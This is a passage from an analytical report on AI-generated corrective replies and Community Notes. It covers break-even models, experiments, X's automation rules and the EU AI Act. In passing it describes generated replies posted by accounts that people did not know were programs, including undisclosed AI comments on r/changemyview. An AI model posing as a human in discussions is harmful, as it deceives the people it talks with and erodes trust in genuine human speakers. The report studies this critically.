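Even so, the case shows a kind of harm that none of the usual measures would detect. A researcher who counted insults in the threads, or tracked only the people who received the comments, would have stopped collecting data weeks before the row began. The anger was directed mainly at the people who ran the accounts, who had not taken part in any of the discussions under their own names. Automated replies may also harm people who write their own corrections. Once users know that some courteous, well-informed strangers were programs, they have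 more reason to accuse the next one of being a bot, and a person who has spent half an hour writing a careful reply is likely to feel insulted.

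## What happens when there are many more replies

Generated corrections could increase the number of arguments on a platform even if each one is less likely to start an argument than a human correction, because a generator can write far more corrections than people do. The effect depends on how many generated replies replace human ones and how many appear where nobody would have replied.

### The break-even point

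In the formula from the first section, replacing *R* human replies and adding *N* new ones changes the expected number of hostile exchanges by *N* · *c* − *R* · (*a* − *c*), where *a* is the risk that a human reply starts a hostile exchange and *c* is the risk that a generated one does. The number therefore rises when

*N* · *c* > *R* · (*a* − *c*).

With the invented figures *R* = 100, *a* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.20, the replacements prevent 10 hostile exchanges, and 50 additional replies add 10 back. The table varies *c* and keeps *R* and *a* the same.

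| Risk of a generated reply (*c*) | Hostile exchanges saved by 100 replacements | Additional replies that cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 | 500 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | −5 | No saving to cancel |

If a generated reply is as likely to start an argument as a human one, replacing human replies with generated ones does not reduce the expected number of arguments, and every additional reply increases it. If a generated reply is more likely to start one, the replacements increase the number too.

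Put more simply, the generator reduces hostile exchanges only if more than *c* / *a* of its replies replace human ones. With *c* = 0.20 and *a* = 0.30, that is more than two-thirds. This form is useful because nobody has measured either risk well, and the break-even share depends only on their ratio. Even if the earlier estimate that about 10 in 100 human corrections draw a personal attack is badly wrong, the break-even share stays the same as long as the estimate for generated replies is wrong by the same factor.

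The calculation leaves out any benefit from additional replies informing bystanders. Someone who cares more about false beliefs than about quarrels might accept many more replies than the break-even number.

### How many replies would be additional

Most false posts get no correction, so a program that answered all of them would mostly add replies. Miyazaki and colleagues found that 14.9% of confirmed false tweets had a debunking reply. If a program answered 100 such tweets once each, and each answer to an already corrected tweet replaced one human reply, about 15 of its replies would replace human ones and 85 would be additional. It would reduce hostile exchanges only if each of its replies were less than 15% as likely to start one as a human reply. For tweets linking to unreliable websites, only 3.2% of which had a debunking reply, the limit would be about 3%.

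These limits are too strict if one generated reply stops several people from writing their own. If each of the 15 tweets would otherwise have drawn four human corrections, and the program's reply prevented all four, then 100 generated replies would replace 60 human ones, and the limit would be 60%.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a generated correction discourages people from posting their own. The best guide is work on replies to hate speech. In *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, a report for the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026) note that people who see an existing reply may assume that somebody has dealt with the problem. But they also cite research in which existing replies encouraged others to join in. If generated corrections have that effect, they would also increase the number of human replies.

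A drafting tool should do better than an automated account, because it writes a reply only when somebody asks for one. Obermaier and colleagues expect such tools to reach mostly people who already want to respond, since users have to install them or take notice of their prompts. The drafts would then tend to replace replies that people would have written themselves, although Malhotra and colleagues' interviews suggest that the tools might also attract people who now stay silent.

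The risk from each generated reply might also change as the number grows. A poster may not mind one polite correction but may lose patience with the tenth that week. Chuai and colleagues' research on Community Notes is mildly reassuring, since it found no sign that people reacted more strongly after several corrections. But those people each received a few notes, not many replies addressed to them.

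### What writing help did to a discussion

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested what happens to a conversation when everyone in it has AI help. They recruited 680 Americans and put them in groups of five on a website that resembled Reddit. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, about whether cats are smarter than dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI help, and the others had one of four tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

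- *Chat*: an assistant in a side window that answered questions.
- *Conversation starters*: ideas for how to begin a reply.
- *Feedback*: comments on a draft.
- *Suggestions*: three ready-made replies, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing.

All four tools led people to write longer comments. Comments averaged about 29 words with the chat assistant and 19 without help. People who had the chat assistant or the ready-made replies also became more likely to say that AI would encourage them to join online discussions. Conversation starters raised by about 35% the odds that a comment would get an answer.

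People did not enjoy the extra text. Comments drew more "dislike" reactions with each of the four tools, and participants found other people's comments less informative with the chat assistant and conversation starters. The researchers also report that most of the tools lowered people's ratings of the replies they received, but this evidence is weaker. After they adjusted for participants' age, party and other traits, the drop was clear only for conversation starters.

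Participants also suspected one another of using AI. In groups with an AI tool, they thought about 40% of the other members had used it, compared with 14% in groups without one. This suspicion could make people ruder to a human who corrects them, although the experiment did not test that.

The results apply only loosely to corrective replies, because participants weren't asked to correct anyone and a "dislike" is not a personal attack. Writing help might also produce fewer corrections than the growth in text implies. When participants used a ready-made reply, they chose the agreeing one 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21% of the time, so a tool that writes only corrections would offer the kind of reply they chose least often.

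### Notes that a program writes and people approve

A platform can also correct a post without replying to the poster, as Community Notes does on X. Since September 2025, X has let developers connect programs that propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help run this system, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

X gives the programs lists of posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true. A program picks posts and proposes notes. Human contributors then rate the notes, which are labeled as AI-generated, and X applies its usual test of agreement between opposing raters. Before a new program can submit notes for rating, it has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. A classifier must flag no more than 2% of them as abusive, and at least 95% must contain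 working links.

X then limits each program's daily output according to its success. The measure is

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes,

leaving out undecided notes that few people have rated. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. A program that annoys people of either political side therefore loses the right to write much. MisinfoCorrect's training had nothing similar.

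These filters remove almost all drafts. X's own program, the Community Writer, uses Grok models. Over four weeks in June 2026, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from the largest list, submitted notes for 8,981 of them, and got a helpful rating on 946. A reply generator that posted every draft would have replied to about 81 posts for each post that received a visible note.

The programme also offers rare evidence on whether AI notes replace human notes or add to them. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as additional. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. But the researchers suggest the 42% arose because people saw the AI note, found it good enough, and chose not to write another. If so, those AI notes replaced human ones.

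A rough calculation separates the additional notes from those that replaced human ones. For every 100 helpful notes a day just before the first AI writer joined, there were 186 a day in September 2026. The Community Writer wrote 52% of helpful notes in June. If it kept that share, it wrote about 97 of the 186, leaving 89 for everyone else. On that estimate, about 11 of its 97 notes replaced human ones and 86 were additional. The number of replacements is probably higher, because other AI writers wrote some of the remaining 89, though people might also have written fewer or more notes for unrelated reasons. If corrective replies split the same way, hostile exchanges would increase unless a generated reply was at most about one-ninth as likely to cause one as a human reply.

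That growth matters less for notes because the poster has no particular person to argue with, and readers reply less after a note appears, though their replies are a little angrier.

### Where notes fail

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built an AI note writer before the 2026 US midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how it looks for requests for notes about elections, searches for evidence and drafts a correction. Several language models check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before submitting it.

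Finding evidence was harder than she expected. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often post explanations on social media, where the program can't read them, so it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already said. A program also can't investigate a new rumour, such as a video that seems to show a ballot worker cheating, and some rumours turn out to be true. An automatic reply written in the first hour would often rest on poor evidence.

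Accurate notes often never appear. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late batch of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral election included none for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, counted fifty notes written to correct the claim. X showed none of them, because raters from different sides did not agree. The problem continued in the autumn, when notes were missing from 93.1% of the false midterm claims that NewsGuard checked, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

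The approval rule therefore keeps corrections away from many of the subjects people argue about most. That is bad for accuracy, but it probably prevents some arguments. A reply generator has no such rule, so many of its additional replies would appear in partisan threads where no note could be approved.

Human raters also keep mistaken notes off the site, such as an AI note, found by Columbia Journalism Review, that called Donald Trump a "private citizen". In *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform*, a study published by the think tank R Street, the raters' most common complaint was that AI notes were unnecessary. The study attributes this to programs that target posts making no factual claim. RARG made the same mistake when it answered a joke about vaccines. Volunteers spend a little time on an unnecessary note before it disappears, but an unnecessary reply reaches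 the person it wrongly corrects.

Volunteers' time is also limited. More than half of the notes that never reach a verdict have fewer than ten ratings, in practice the minimum for a verdict of "helpful". To save ratings, the Community Writer deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail.

Another concern is who controls the notes. DiResta points out that X itself runs the six most productive AI writers. Indicator, a publication about online deception, argues that a few operators have gained power over a community project because their programs choose the languages and topics. Miller and colleagues respond that the Community Writer uses the same public access as everyone else's programs and that human raters still decide what appears. However, raters can't make X's program write about a subject it skips, even though they can reject the notes it writes.

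### What X, Reddit and the European Union allow

An account that corrects strangers automatically would break X's rules. X's *Automation rules*, last updated in April 2026, prohibit unsolicited automated replies to large numbers of people, such as replies triggered by keyword searches. The recipient must first have asked for contact, for instance by mentioning the account, and following the account doesn't count. The operator may send only one automated reply per interaction and must offer an easy way to opt out. The operator also needs X's written approval before using AI to write a bot's replies.

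X's *Developer Guidelines* require an automated account to carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a person manages. It may not pose as a human. X also bars developers from inferring users' politics or health, which rules out some of the ways researchers have tried to tailor replies.

In February 2026, X backed these rules with a technical limit on replies sent through its API, the channel that programs use to post. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026) reports that X blamed a flood of low-quality generated replies, many from accounts trying to attract attention. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the limit doesn't apply to large business customers or public utility apps, and people can still type replies themselves. A drafting tool is therefore still usable as long as a person posts the text.

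The restrictions also make it harder to find out how risky generated replies are. X's current rules prohibit automated likes, bulk following and unsolicited automated replies. Mosleh and colleagues' 2021 experiment used all three, so researchers would need an exception to repeat it.

Volunteer moderators set many of the rules for their own Reddit communities. The moderators of r/changemyview had already banned undisclosed AI-generated comments when the University of Zurich researchers posted theirs.

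Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets disclosure rules that apply from 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems which interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

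An organisation that runs an automated corrector would therefore normally have to disclose it, but an organisation whose staff check and take responsibility for each reply might not. The Act's duties for organisations that use AI don't apply to individuals who use it for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who uses a drafting tool to correct a stranger need not mention it. The Act doesn't settle whether people may send strangers unrequested corrections, so a platform's own rules matter more on that question.

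### Keeping a person in charge

Obermaier and colleagues recommend a "machine-in-the-loop" approach to replying to hate speech, in which people decide what to say and AI helps them respond. They developed this advice at a workshop of researchers and practitioners, and several of their reasons apply equally to misinformation.

Obermaier and colleagues warn that unsupervised programs make errors and have unintended effects. They also fear that people will feel less responsible for speaking up if a machine does it for them. At large scale, generated replies could drown out real conversations, and readers who see many formulaic messages may come to distrust messages in general. The researchers suggest that AI help with facts and logical arguments while people offer empathy and solidarity.

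The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Obermaier and colleagues admit that there is "very little evidence" about what large numbers of generated replies do to a platform. They also cite Bär and colleagues' experiment as showing that people reacted badly to replies that seemed inauthentic, but the experiment did not test this. The case for catching errors is stronger, because human reviewers in the Polish field experiment rejected nearly a third of the generated replies before anyone else saw them.

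Human approval may not limit the number of replies much. Counting every list, second attempts and revisions, the Community Writer drafted notes about 240,000 times in the four weeks, or about 8,600 times a day. At one minute per draft, 18 people working eight hours a day could review them all. But someone who approves a draft every minute all day may stop reading carefully. Obermaier and colleagues describe a similar danger for ordinary users, who may accept a suggestion without thinking or without feeling that the words are their own. They advise people to read a message aloud before sending it, or imagine sending it to a family member they love.
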